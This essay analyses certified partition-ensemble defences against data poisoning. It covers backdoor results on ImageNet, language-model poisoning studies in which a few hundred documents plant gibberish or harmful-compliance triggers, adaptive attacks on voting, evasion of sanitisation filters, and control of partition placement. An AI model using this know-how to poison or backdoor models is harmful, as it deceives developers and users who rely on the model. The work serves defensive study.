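Voting protects less, or not at all, when the clean votes are scattered. For example, if four votes out of 15 were enough for class 0 to win, an attack with a 30 per cent chance of fooling each base model would have a 70 per cent chance of fooling the ensemble. The clean votes were probably scattered on ImageNet, where the 16 base models had an average accuracy of only 10.93 per cent.

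The strongest ImageNet results show that the base models themselves were harder to fool than the single model. Class 0 wins every tie because it has the lowest index, so eight of the 16 votes are enough for it to win. In the one-pixel attack with 1,281 poisoned images, class 0 lost on 99.65 per cent of the validation images, so at most seven base models voted for it on each of those. Even if all 16 voted for it on the remaining images, the trigger fooled the average base model on at most 44 per cent of the validation set, compared with 67.36 per cent for the single model.

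This bound does not assume that the base models err independently. By the same calculation, the attack with 3,843 one-pixel images had a success rate of at most 45 per cent on the base models, compared with 80.89 per cent on the single model. For the attack with 32 large squares, the rates were at most 56 per cent and 70.27 per cent. In all three cases, the base models and the single model had about the same share of poison in their training data, so attack success fell with the size of the training set, as the definition of poisoning overfitting requires. The actual rates for the base models were probably well below these limits.

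### The number of poisoned samples and their share

Wang and Feizi arrange their results by the total number of poisoned images. Dividing that total by k gives the average number per base model, which lets us compare cases with similar numbers of poisoned images per model but different poisoned shares. The table shows this comparison for the one-pixel trigger.

| Models | Poisoned images in total | Average per model | Share of training data | Attack success rate |
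|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,843 | 240 | 0.3% | 2.13% |
| 3 | 1,281 | 427 | 0.1% | 15.45% |
| 9 | 3,843 | 427 | 0.3% | 16.93% |
| 4 | 3,843 | 961 | 0.3% | 66.90% |
| 1 | 1,281 | 1,281 | 0.1% | 67.36% |
| 3 | 3,843 | 1,281 | 0.3% | 75.04% |

The number of poisoned images per base model affected the attack's success rate far more than their share of the training data did. At a constant share of 0.3 per cent, the success rate rose from 2.13 to 75.04 per cent as the number per model rose from 240 to 1,281. Tripling the share barely changed the success rate when each model had 427 poisoned images, and raised it by about eight percentage points when each had 1,281.

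The number of poisoned images is not the only factor, however. A single model with 384 one-pixel images in its training data chose class 0 on 0.52 per cent of the validation images, while an ensemble of four with about 320 per base model did so on 4.48 per cent. The single model had four times as much training data as each base model, which may have diluted the poison.

Dilution mattered more for the large square. With eight stamped images per base model, the attack succeeded on 56.86 per cent of images against four base models and on 83.50 per cent against 16. Each of the 16 models had a quarter as much training data as each of the four, so eight stamped images made up a larger share of that data.

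These figures also give a rough idea of how many more poisoned images an attacker needed when the data was partitioned. With the one-pixel trigger, an attacker needed three times as many against four base models as against a single model to reach a success rate of about 67 per cent. If only the number of poisoned images per model mattered, the attacker would have needed four times as many. With the large square, 32 images gave a success rate of 70.27 per cent against a single model. Interpolation between the tested budgets suggests that the same rate would have required about 50 images against four base models and about 100 against 16, only about three times as many as against a single model.

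### Narrower models and shorter training

The base models differed from the single model in width and number of training steps, as well as in the size of their training sets. To save computation, Wang and Feizi divided the width of each network's layers by √k, so with k = 16 the base models were a quarter as wide as the single model. They also trained every network for 20 passes over its own data, so at the same batch size, each base model took one-sixteenth as many training steps as the single model.

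Either change could have weakened the backdoor. A narrower network has less capacity to learn a rare pattern, and a shorter training run gives it fewer chances to learn one. In the attack with 1,281 poisoned images, a single model processed poisoned images about 25,600 times during training, while each of the 16 base models did so about 1,600 times.

The width probably mattered less. Halving the width of the single model reduced its clean accuracy by less than two percentage points. The base models could also learn an easy trigger, since 384 large squares, about 24 per partition, had a success rate of 97.25 per cent against the ensemble of 16. But neither result shows how width and training length affect how well the models learn a trigger as faint as one pixel.

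Overfitting and short training would weaken the attack in different ways. If the base models overfitted, they would label the poisoned training images as class 0 but not respond to the trigger in new images, and more training might not help the attacker. If they were trained too little, they might not have learned even the poisoned training images, and longer training could make the backdoor effective. Wang and Feizi do not report how the base models classified the poisoned training images, which would help distinguish the two cases. Training full-width models on individual partitions for as many steps as the single model was trained would also help.

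### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Research on language models has produced much larger-scale evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. It reports what they describe as the largest experiments on poisoning during pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of general text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models also trained on more clean text.

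The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and trained each configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the text had visibly degraded. By the end of training, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035 per cent for the 600-million-parameter model, about 20 times as large a share, yet the effect was similar.

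Model size and the amount of clean text grew together in the main comparison. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may have offset the dilution of the poison. The fine-tuning experiments avoid this problem because they varied the amount of clean data but kept the model fixed. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on attack success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo.

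A later fine-tuning experiment supports this. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different amounts of poisoned and clean data. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the training set.

If this pattern also holds for the base models of an ensemble, it favours partitioning. When an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples, dividing the data among k base models divides the attack's effective size by k. Partitioning would not help if success depended on the share of poison, because each partition would have the same share as the whole dataset.

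The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting that text into 20 partitions would put 13 billion tokens in each, close to the 12 billion the 600-million-parameter model trained on. If an attacker had planted 250 documents, each partition would receive 12 or 13. The smaller model withstood 100, so 20 base models of that size would probably all withstand the attack. With random placement, the attacker would need between 2,000 and 5,000 documents to give each partition the 100 to 250 that it seems to take to poison a base model.

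Souly and colleagues did not test ensembles, so this is an extrapolation. The defence would also greatly reduce quality, because 20 voting models with 600 million parameters each would hardly replace one model with 13 billion. Larger base models might be more useful, but they might also learn the backdoor from fewer documents.

In one of their smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues continued the pretraining of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. When they packed more poisoned samples into each training batch, the attack needed more poisoned samples in total. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poison. If so, the base models on ImageNet may have resisted the one-pixel trigger partly because their short training included fewer such steps.

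The near-constant count is consistent with the Lethal Dose Conjecture, under which the best defence can tolerate more poison as the dataset grows, because an ordinary model may fall far short of that limit. A developer who keeps the partitions at a fixed size can add more base models as the dataset grows. An attacker who needs a fixed number of documents in each of about half the partitions then needs more documents in total.

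### A theory based on the share of poison

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for why backdoors can work when only a very small share of the training data is poisoned. It analyses a classifier with a single artificial neuron. A fraction π of the training samples from one class carries a trigger of strength α and the wrong label, and the paper calculates how large α must be for the attack to succeed.

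The first case is a linear classifier, which stands for networks whose internal features barely change during training. The poison tilts the classifier towards the trigger in proportion to πα, where π is the amount of poison and α is the strength of the trigger. At test time the trigger shifts the input by α in the same direction, so the total effect is proportional to πα². For the effect to stay constant, α has to be proportional to π^(−1/2), so an attacker who uses a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong.

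If the neuron can also learn a new feature, the poison turns it into a detector for the trigger. The effect is proportional to πα⁴, so to keep it constant as the share of poison π falls, the trigger strength α must grow in proportion to π^(−1/4). With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger has to be only about 3.2 times as strong. In experiments on synthetic data, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images, networks that learned their features needed weaker triggers than networks with frozen features at every share of poison.

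The result is consistent with the language model experiments, but it does not imply that a constant number of poisoned samples is enough. If the dataset grows 20-fold and the number of poisoned samples stays the same, the trigger still must be about 2.1 times as strong, compared with 4.5 times for the linear classifier.

The calculation also gives no reason to expect partitioning to help. It uses the exact distribution of the data, as if the training set were unlimited, so its result depends on the share of poison but not on the number of samples. Random partitioning leaves that share unchanged. Poisoning overfitting occurs only with finite training sets, which Seddik and Seddik leave to future work.

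### Whether partitioning helps or harms

Partitioning made backdoors less effective on ImageNet, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that a single model can be certified against more label flips than an ensemble of the same kind of model. Both results can be correct, because how much poison a base model withstands depends on the amount of data differently in each case.

As a simplification, suppose an attacker needs c poisoned samples to defeat a single model trained on all the data, and c/k^a to defeat a base model trained on 1/k of it. The attacker needs a fixed share of the training data if a = 1, and a fixed number of samples, however much clean data there is, if a = 0. Suppose also that all base models initially agree, so the attacker has to defeat about half of them.

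An attacker whose samples land evenly across the partitions needs about c × k^(1 − a) samples in total. An attacker who can choose which partitions to poison needs half as many, because half of the partitions can stay clean. The table gives the totals for 16 base models.

| Exponent a | Needed per base model | Total if spread evenly | Total if concentrated in half the partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
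| 1 | c/16 | c | c/2 |
| 0.5 | c/4 | 4c | 2c |
| 0 | c | 16c | 8c |

When a = 1, partitioning at best makes no difference, and it halves the amount of poison needed by an attacker who can choose where the poison goes. Hammoudeh and Lowd described this case for nearest-neighbour classifiers, and it also fits the CIFAR-10 results of Mohgaonkar and colleagues for support vector machines.

The near-constant counts for language models suggest an exponent close to 0, where partitioning helps most. Weakly regularised kernel regression and the one-sample backdoor of Peinemann and colleagues are also close to this case.

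The ImageNet backdoors fall in between. The estimated increases in the poison required, given earlier, correspond to an exponent a of about 0.2 for the one-pixel trigger and about 0.6 for the large square. These values are rough because they include the effects of voting and of the changes in width and training length. Against an attacker who can choose which partitions to poison, an ensemble with 16 partitions withstands more poison than a single model only if a is below 0.75.

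The two kinds of experiment also involve different attackers. The label-flipping certificates assume that the attacker knows the training set and picks the most damaging flips for one test input. The ImageNet backdoors used randomly chosen training images and had to work on the whole validation set. Partitioning might therefore make an ensemble more resistant to a crude backdoor but less resistant to carefully chosen label flips. Neither Wang and Feizi nor Mohgaonkar and colleagues measured both kinds of resistance on one ensemble.

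The learning methods differ too. Mohgaonkar and colleagues mostly used classifiers with fixed features, while the ImageNet networks had to learn the trigger from the poisoned images. Learning it requires a certain number of examples, which is plausibly why splitting up the poisoned images weakened the attack.

Before building an ensemble, a defender can estimate the exponent for a particular attack by training models on different fractions of the data and measuring how much poison each withstands. These tests take fairly little compute. For k = 16, one ImageNet base model took about 0.2 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with 5.3 hours for the single model. The estimate would hold only for the attack tested, and a better-designed attack could have a higher exponent.

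## Whether the attacks tested were strong enough

Neither the ImageNet backdoors nor the attack on preference data was designed to defeat a voting ensemble, so part of the gap between certified and empirical robustness may exist only because nobody has attacked these defences well. The gap could also arise because base models withstand more poison than the black-box certificates assume. The white-box certificates support this explanation for label flipping.

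### Filters that failed against stronger attacks

Sceptics can point to the history of data sanitisation, a defence that removes unusual-looking samples before training. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studied five such filters, including one that discarded points far from the average of their class and another that discarded points far from their nearest neighbours. None of the existing attacks tested got past the filters.

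They then designed three attacks to evade the filters. Adding 3 per cent poisoned data raised the test error of a linear classifier from 3 to 24 per cent on Enron emails and from 12 to 29 per cent on film reviews. To get past the nearest-neighbour filter, they placed poisoned points close together so that none looked isolated. For filters that are harder to mislead with a few clustered points, they searched for the most damaging points that the filter would accept.

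Tests using only the older attacks would have suggested that the filters worked. Koh and colleagues warn that such tests "might give a false sense of security". Later researchers accepted the result, and *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) describes these filters as easily broken because they rely on poisoned samples lying far from clean ones.

DPA's certificate holds against any attacker within the budget, and DPA does not have to recognise poison. But 3 per cent of CIFAR-10 is 1,500 images, while DPA's best median certificate there covers 9 changes. Beyond the certificate, the ensemble's robustness depends on the poison overfitting, which a well-designed attack might avoid.

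The attacks on filters would not work unchanged against DPA. Koh and colleagues proved that for a two-class support vector machine, many copies of just two distinct points can do as much damage as a more varied set. DPA's hash puts all copies of a point in the same partition, so the poison would reach at most two base models.

### How much success depends on the test setup

Small changes in an experiment can determine whether an attack succeeds. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) recreated four well-known attacks on CIFAR-10 under conditions close to the original ones, then changed one part of the setup at a time. The table gives success rates over 100 trials.

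| Attack | Original conditions | Standard training | ResNet-18 as the victim | Smaller perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (Poison Frogs) | 92% | 51% | 4% | 7% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 12% | 88% | 80% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 80% | 10% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 18% | 59% |

"Standard training" means the method most developers use, which is stochastic gradient descent with normalised and randomly altered images. ResNet-18 is a common image network and was already part of the original conditions for the convex polytope attack. For that attack under standard training, the paper's main text gives 19 per cent, but its appendix gives 12 per cent.

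The same sensitivity makes a failed attack on an ensemble hard to interpret. The attack may have failed because of the base models' architecture or training method, in which case it would also have failed against a single model of that kind.

The choice of attack affects how robust a training method appears. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested six attacks on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images, or 1 per cent of the training set. Five of the attacks succeeded in fewer than 3 per cent of trials, while the sixth, Witches' Brew, succeeded in 26 per cent. Without Witches' Brew, training from scratch would have looked almost immune to clean-label poisoning. On TinyImageNet, a larger dataset, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded in 44 per cent of trials, compared with only 2.33 per cent on CIFAR-10.

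Researchers have tested ensembles against some of these optimised attacks. According to Wang and Feizi, the benchmark by Baracaldo and colleagues, in which DPA and Finite Aggregation did fairly well, included Witches' Brew and the clean-label backdoor. This is better evidence than the black squares alone, but a defence can do well against a standard attack and still fail against one adapted to that defence.

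Another experiment by Schwarzschild and colleagues raises doubt about whether poisoning overfitting applies to all attacks. They kept the poisoned share at 1 per cent and varied the size of the training set. If poisoning overfitting applied to every attack, success rates should have fallen as the training set shrank, but the four attacks showed no consistent trend. Three of the four were tested on models already trained on clean data, where the attacker can exploit existing features and the model does not have to learn a new pattern. Partitioning may weaken such attacks less than it weakens one that uses a randomly placed black square.

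### Why an adaptive attack is hard

An adaptive attack on an ensemble has to account for the partitions, the training of the base models and the vote. Suppose the attacker wants as many votes as possible for class a on a test input x. The problem is to choose a set of poisoned samples P that maximises

Σᵢ 1[f(θᵢ, x) = a]

where θᵢ are the parameters that result from training on partition i together with the samples in P that hash to it. The expression in brackets counts as 1 if base model i votes for a and as 0 if it does not.

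Optimising through training is hard even with one model. Koh and colleagues point out that even searching for a local improvement with gradients is slow. The ensemble adds further difficulties:

- A tiny change to an image can move it to another partition. The hash output jumps from one whole number to another, so it has no useful gradient.
- To find out how a poisoned sample should change, the attacker has to trace its effect back through the training of the base model that receives it. With many poisoned partitions, this means tracing many training runs.
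- A vote either changes or stays the same. If a poisoned sample raises a base model's score for class a from 10 to 40 per cent, the attack has made progress, but the vote count may not show it.

Some of these difficulties have plausible workarounds. An attacker could maximise the average score for class a instead of the number of votes, since the average changes smoothly. Disjoint partitions also help the attacker, who can treat each base model as a separate, smaller problem after deciding how to distribute the poison. Changing a poisoned sample that stays in its partition requires retraining only one model.

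The computation need not be prohibitive either. Wang and Feizi trained all 16 of their narrower ImageNet models in 2.9 hours on one graphics processor, less time than the single model took.

Koh and colleagues also found a shortcut for optimising through training. They first chose target parameters for the defender's model that gave a high test error but a low training error, then looked for poisoned points that would make training arrive at them. This worked for linear classifiers, whose training has a single optimum that is easy to describe. Deep networks have no such optimum, so an attack on an ensemble of them would need a different approximation.

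### The transfer attack on graph networks

A simpler option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker optimises the poison against a surrogate model and then uses it against the target. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* reports such a test on networks that classify nodes in a graph, such as papers linked by citations. The attacker poisons the graph by adding or removing links.

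The researchers used Meta-PGD, a gradient-based attack from 2022, to choose which links to add or remove, with a single graph convolutional network (GCN) as the surrogate. They then tested the altered graph on an ensemble with 800 partitions, whose certificates can cover at most 400 such changes. The ensemble's accuracy remained stable, and the researchers describe the attack as largely ineffective.

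They suggest two reasons. The attack was optimised for one GCN and took no account of the ensemble, and partitioning scattered the harmful links across many separately trained models. They do not treat the result as proof that the ensemble is robust. They consider adaptive attacks on partition ensembles an important open problem, and think that solving it would allow a more rigorous test of how close the certificates are to the true limit.

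Another possible reason is that the base models rely mainly on the content of the nodes, which the attacker cannot change. The attack would then have little effect on them even without a vote. Cora-ML, one of the citation graphs on which ensembles with 800 partitions were certified, has 7,981 links, so each partition receives only about ten. To compensate, each base model's training adds predicted links between nodes that appear to belong to the same class, but with so few original links, those predictions must rest largely on node content. A network that ignores links altogether, and so cannot be affected by poisoned ones, classifies 74.02 per cent of the Cora-ML test nodes correctly, compared with 78.77 per cent for a GCN trained on the whole graph.

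Transfer attacks often fail against single models too. In tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85 per cent of trials on CIFAR-10 when the victim used the same pre-trained network as the attacker, but in only 8.5 per cent when the victim used a different one. On TinyImageNet, success fell from 100 to 10.5 per cent. A transfer attack's failure against an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that the voting stopped it.

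The number of partitions is another reason for caution. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that black-box certificates for label flipping become nearly exact as partitions shrink, and the graph researchers expect something similar in their setting. If they are right, attacks only slightly larger than the certified sizes could defeat the ensemble of 800, and the transfer attack did not find them.

### Whether an attacker can choose the partition

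An adaptive attacker would also want to choose which base models receive the poison. This doesn't affect the certificate, because Levine and Feizi's proof already accounts for the placement that is best for the attacker.

The experimental results, however, come from ImageNet attacks that poisoned randomly chosen images and let the hash assign them to partitions. If the largest one-pixel attack had concentrated its poisoned images in nine of the 16 partitions, each of the nine would have held 427 instead of about 240. With 427 per partition, the attack succeeded on 15 to 17 per cent of inputs against smaller ensembles, compared with 2.13 per cent against the ensemble of 16. These figures are only a rough guide to the effect of concentration, because the poison would make up a larger share of each affected partition than in the smaller ensembles, but the attacker might also need the votes of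 nearly all nine models.

How easily an attacker can control placement depends on the hash. With Levine and Feizi's pixel sum, an attacker can easily predict that brightening one pixel by one level will raise the sum by one and move the image to the next partition. With Wang and Feizi's randomly weighted sum, an attacker who does not know the weights cannot predict how a change to the image will affect its partition.

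Wang and Feizi also prove that two different images have the same hash value with probability at most 1/p, where p is the large prime used in the hash. They used two independent sets of weights, which makes the probability of any collision among the 1.28 million training images about 10^−17. This bound is useful because unique hash values let the defender quickly put the samples in a fixed order before training. However, it applies to whole hash values, and with 16 partitions, two images with different hash values still have about a one in sixteen chance of sharing a partition.

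The bound also assumes that the images were chosen independently of the weights. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate any image's partition in advance and choose images accordingly, so random weights make placement harder to control only if the defender keeps them secret. The graph ensembles use MD5, a public hash function that uses no secret, although its output looks random. Anyone who knows the node features and the number of partitions can work out where a link will go.

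Koh and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defender's training procedure, reasoning that a defence should not depend on the attacker's ignorance. By that standard, an experiment on an ensemble should give the attacker the hash function and its weights. Results with randomly placed poison apply only to attackers who cannot or do not control its placement.

### Simple patches and newer attacks

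Wang and Feizi regard their black squares as strong attacks on DPA, because DPA never inspects or filters its training data and an attacker therefore gains nothing by hiding the poison. They accept that such simple attacks are not generally considered strong, since a person could see the patches and the labels do not match the images.

This argument is convincing for the large square, which is easy to learn and defeated the ensemble with a few hundred images, but much less so for the single pixel, which was meant to represent a subtle attack. The most impressive evidence of robustness therefore comes from an attack that used a much weaker trigger to avoid an inspection that DPA does not carry out.

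Even the large square patch was not designed to defeat the ensemble's vote. Wang and Feizi did not try to find poisoned samples from which a small model would learn quickly. A patch can be strong against a defence that does no filtering and still be far from the best attack on an ensemble.

Stronger poisoning attacks have appeared since then. Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, adapted methods from distributed learning, where a dishonest participant can send harmful parameter updates directly. They calculated such an update and searched for images that would produce a similar one during training. On CIFAR-10, when poison made up 1 per cent of the data at each training step, training collapsed in three of four runs. They describe this as the first poisoning attack to reduce a neural network to random guessing with a minority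 of poisoned points.

The attack was tested on networks that average the updates from all samples and on networks protected by Multi-Krum, which discards updates that differ too much from the others. It was not tested on voting ensembles. With the widely used Adam optimizer, the attack slowed training but did not make it collapse.

The threat model is also very different from DPA's. The attacker knows the model's current parameters and inserts newly designed images at every step, which Bouaziz and colleagues call impractical for now. Inserting a new 1 per cent at each step over 50 passes through the data would add about half as many distinct images as the training set contains. A DPA certificate applies to a dataset fixed before training starts, so the 1 per cent cannot be compared with a certified budget. The result is still relevant as a precedent, because earlier poisoning attacks had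 only slightly reduced the accuracy of neural networks.

### Label flipping as a test case

The dispute can be settled for label flipping, because Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute a white-box certificate by solving the attacker's problem. If the flip counts for the base models are exact, the solution is also the best possible adaptive attack. Weak attacks therefore cannot explain why, with 10 partitions on CIFAR-10, the white-box median is 219 flips while the black-box ceiling is 5. The result applies to very wide networks with fixed features, but it shows that a large gap can exist even when the attack is as strong as possible.

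The same method supports the sceptics when partitions are small and the two certificates nearly coincide. If such an ensemble withstood several times its certified number of flips in an experiment, the attack would have been far from optimal.

The ImageNet partitions had about 80 images per class, while the CIFAR-10 partitions had 500 per class when there were 10 partitions and 5 when there were 1,000. Size alone would place ImageNet between the two CIFAR-10 cases, but the comparison is uncertain because the ImageNet attackers changed images as well as labels. The type of attack can affect whether regularisation helps. Strong regularisation produced the largest white-box certificates against label flips, but Koh and colleagues found that it can make a linear classifier more vulnerable to inserted points.

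The Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang and colleagues supports those who doubt that the attacks tested were strong enough, when attackers can insert any sample. The failed ImageNet attack used 1,281 one-pixel images, but the conjecture cannot yet show how many of them a better attacker would have needed, because nobody knows its constant for photographs or text.

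## How to compare a certificate with an attack

A certificate and an attack result can also differ widely because they measure different things. Suppose a certificate covers 8 changes and an attack with 80 poisoned images fails. The apparent tenfold gap depends on whether the attacker inserted or altered the images, whether one poisoned dataset had to work on every test input, and which outcomes counted as a successful attack.

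### Units

DPA counts an altered image as two changes, so a certificate for 8 changes covers 8 inserted images but only 4 altered ones. If the attacker in the example altered 80 images, the attack made 160 changes, 20 times as many as the certificate covers.

Wang and Feizi's failed one-pixel attack altered 1,281 existing ImageNet images. In DPA's unit, altering an image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so the attack made 2,562 changes, about 320 times the ceiling of 8. Dividing the number of images by the ceiling gives about 160, half the correct ratio.

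Percentages can also mislead because papers take them of different totals. Chen and colleagues state budgets as a percentage of the number of base models. With 100 base models on CIFAR-10, a budget of 25 per cent is 25 changes, or 0.05 per cent of the training set. Attack papers usually give a percentage of the training set. *SoK*, the review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that the most common poisoning rates are 1 and 5 per cent, which on CIFAR-10 means 500 and 2,500 altered images. A typical backdoor experiment on CIFAR-10 therefore starts at more than 100 times DPA's best median certificate of 9 changes and leaves the range in between untested.

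### One poisoned dataset for every input

Ordinary certificates let the attacker use a different poisoned dataset for each test input, but a real attacker has only one. The table shows how five base models vote on three photographs of dogs.

| Photograph | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog | dog | dog | cat | cat |
| B | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog |
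| C | dog | dog | cat | dog | cat |

Dog wins each vote by 3 to 2, so one changed vote can overturn any of the three predictions. At a budget of one change, the individual certificates therefore guarantee none of them. But no base model votes for dog on all three photographs, so an attacker who corrupts one model can change at most two predictions. Corrupting model 3, for example, changes the predictions for A and B but not for C. A collective certificate can therefore guarantee that at least one of the three predictions survives any single change.

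Chen and colleagues compute this certificate by solving the attacker's problem for the whole test set. With disjoint partitions, let A(g) be 1 if the attacker corrupts base model g and 0 if not. The attacker tries to change as many predictions as possible, subject to

Σ_g A(g) ≤ insertions + deletions + 2 × alterations

For a given test input and rival class, let a be the number of corrupted models that originally voted for the winner, and let b be the number that originally voted for any class other than the rival. The prediction changes if, for some rival,

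W − a < R + b + t/2

where W and R are the original votes for the winner and the rival, and t is 1 if the rival would win a tie. Votes are whole numbers, so the last term matters only in a tie. If the attacker can change at most 3,000 of 10,000 predictions, the collective certificate covers the other 7,000, although it does not identify them.

This is a binary integer linear program, and solving it is NP-hard. To save time, Chen and colleagues drop the inputs that the attacker cannot affect within the budget and split the rest into groups. They solve each group separately and add up the results. This lets the attacker use a different dataset for each group, which can only overstate the damage, so the certificate remains valid. When each group contains a single input, the method gives the ordinary certificates.

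The table shows their CIFAR-10 results as shares of the 10,000 test images. "Protected" means the prediction cannot change, whether or not it is correct.

| Base models | Changes | Protected, individual | Protected, collective | Certified accuracy, individual | Certified accuracy, collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 72.68% | 78.54% | 58.64% | 61.47% |
| 50 | 10 | 53.20% | 59.12% | 47.05% | 51.13% |
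| 100 | 10 | 59.62% | 64.69% | 45.71% | 48.41% |
| 100 | 25 | 25.93% | 29.87% | 23.15% | 26.35% |

The gains range from 2.7 to 5.9 percentage points. The largest relative improvement was on Electricity, a two-class dataset, with 20 base models. There, the individual certificates allowed for 142 changed predictions out of 10,000 after a single change to the training data, and the collective certificate reduced this to 85. The advantage usually shrinks as the budget grows, because an attacker who can make more changes is more likely to find one dataset that overturns most of the vulnerable predictions. The k/2 ceiling also applies to collective certificates.

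The difference in scope therefore explains little of the gap on CIFAR-10. It mattered much more in Ghitu and Wicker's language-model experiments, where a collective certificate greatly raised the share of valid first tokens.

### Indiscriminate attacks

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that certified accuracy can be a very loose bound on the damage from indiscriminate attacks. On MNIST, Finite Aggregation with k = 1,200 has a certified accuracy of zero at 600 poisoned images, or 1 per cent of the training set. Yet with 3 per cent of the training set poisoned, the strongest attack they cite reduced an undefended network's accuracy only from over 99 per cent to about 90 per cent. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is zero at 250 poisoned images, or 0.5 per cent, while the best attack at 3 per cent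 reduced a single network's accuracy from 95 to 81 per cent.

These zeros are less informative than they look because both comparisons take place at the k/2 ceiling, where certified accuracy drops to about zero on any dataset. The MNIST comparison uses 1,200 partitions and 600 poisoned images, and the CIFAR-10 comparison uses 500 and 250. With 3,000 partitions on MNIST, DPA still certified half of the test images at 509 changes, so it would probably certify a fair number at 600.

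Suya and colleagues suggest two reasons for the looseness. Certified accuracy treats the test inputs independently, and the certificates cover attackers who can alter samples at will, while the attacks in question only insert them. They add that a single inserted sample may do little harm to a base model, although the certificates count that model as fully compromised. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that treating the inputs independently accounts for only a few percentage points of the looseness. Even the collective certificate assumes that one poisoned sample can corrupt its base model's predictions on every test input at once.

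The comparison also assumes that the attacks are close to the best possible. Suya and colleagues think a far stronger attack on neural networks is unlikely, because these networks had proved harder to poison than linear models. Bouaziz and colleagues later weakened this argument with an attack that made training collapse, although their attacker had much more access than in ordinary poisoning.

For linear classifiers, Suya and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage that does not depend on any particular attack. Let L be the clean classifier's average loss on clean data, ε the amount of poison relative to the clean data, and ℓ the largest loss that the clean classifier could have on any sample the attacker may insert. The poisoned classifier's error rate is then at most

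L + ε × ℓ

Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss on the poisoned data, so its total loss is no higher than the clean classifier's, which is at most L + εℓ. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, which is at least 1 for each misclassified input, so the error rate cannot exceed the average loss. If L = 0.05, ε = 0.03 and ℓ = 4, no attack can raise the error rate above 17 per cent. The theorem applies to the underlying data distribution, so it holds only approximately for a finite training set.

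This limit depends on what the attacker may insert, whereas a DPA certificate does not. When Suya and colleagues widened the permitted pixel range for MNIST 1s and 7s from 0–1 to 0–3, poisoning raised the error by 4.4 percentage points instead of 2.2. An experiment that allows only valid images therefore tests a weaker attacker than the one a DPA certificate covers.

The dataset matters even more. With 3 per cent poison, the best attack tested raised a linear classifier's error by 2.7 percentage points on MNIST 6s and 9s, and by 31.9 points on Enron emails. The gap between a certificate and an attack may therefore differ greatly from one dataset to another.

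### Outcomes and clean accuracy

A certificate guarantees that a prediction will stay the same under a limited number of changes to the training data, even if the prediction is wrong. With 50 base models on CIFAR-10, the individual certificates at 10 changes cover 53.20 per cent of predictions, but certified accuracy is 47.05 per cent because the other 6.15 points are wrong predictions that the attacker cannot alter.

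Attack success rate counts only predictions of the attacker's chosen class, so it leaves out changes to other classes. Suppose an attacker wants "truck" on 100 test images, none of which the clean ensemble classifies as a truck. The poison changes 25 predictions, 15 of them to "truck", so the attack success rate is 15 per cent. If a collective certificate guarantees that at least 70 predictions stay the same at this budget, the experimental figure to compare it with is the 75 that did. Subtracting the success rate from 100 would give 85 and make the gap look like 15 predictions instead of 5.

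Low clean accuracy can also distort the comparison. An ensemble whose base models always answer "dog" has the maximum certificate on every input and is immune to a backdoor that targets "truck", but it classifies only dogs correctly. *SoK* reports a less extreme case from its own experiments on CIFAR-100 with 0.5 per cent poison. A defence called AIBD reduced the average attack success rate to 0.0 per cent, but its clean accuracy was only 3.5 per cent. Another defence, NAD, had an attack success rate of 32.0 per cent and a clean accuracy of 65.1 per cent.

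The ImageNet ensemble of 16 has a milder form of the same problem, since it was far less accurate on clean data than the single model. A fairer comparison would use settings where both have similar clean accuracy, or plot certified and attacked accuracy against clean accuracy for several ensemble sizes.

### Solving for the worst attack

Even when a certificate and an attack match in units, scope and outcome, a failed attack does not bound the damage a stronger one could do. Exact methods avoid this problem by finding the worst attack and proving that none is worse. Mohgaonkar and colleagues did this for label flips in very wide networks. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) does it for small models trained by gradient descent, including for attacks that alter the training inputs.

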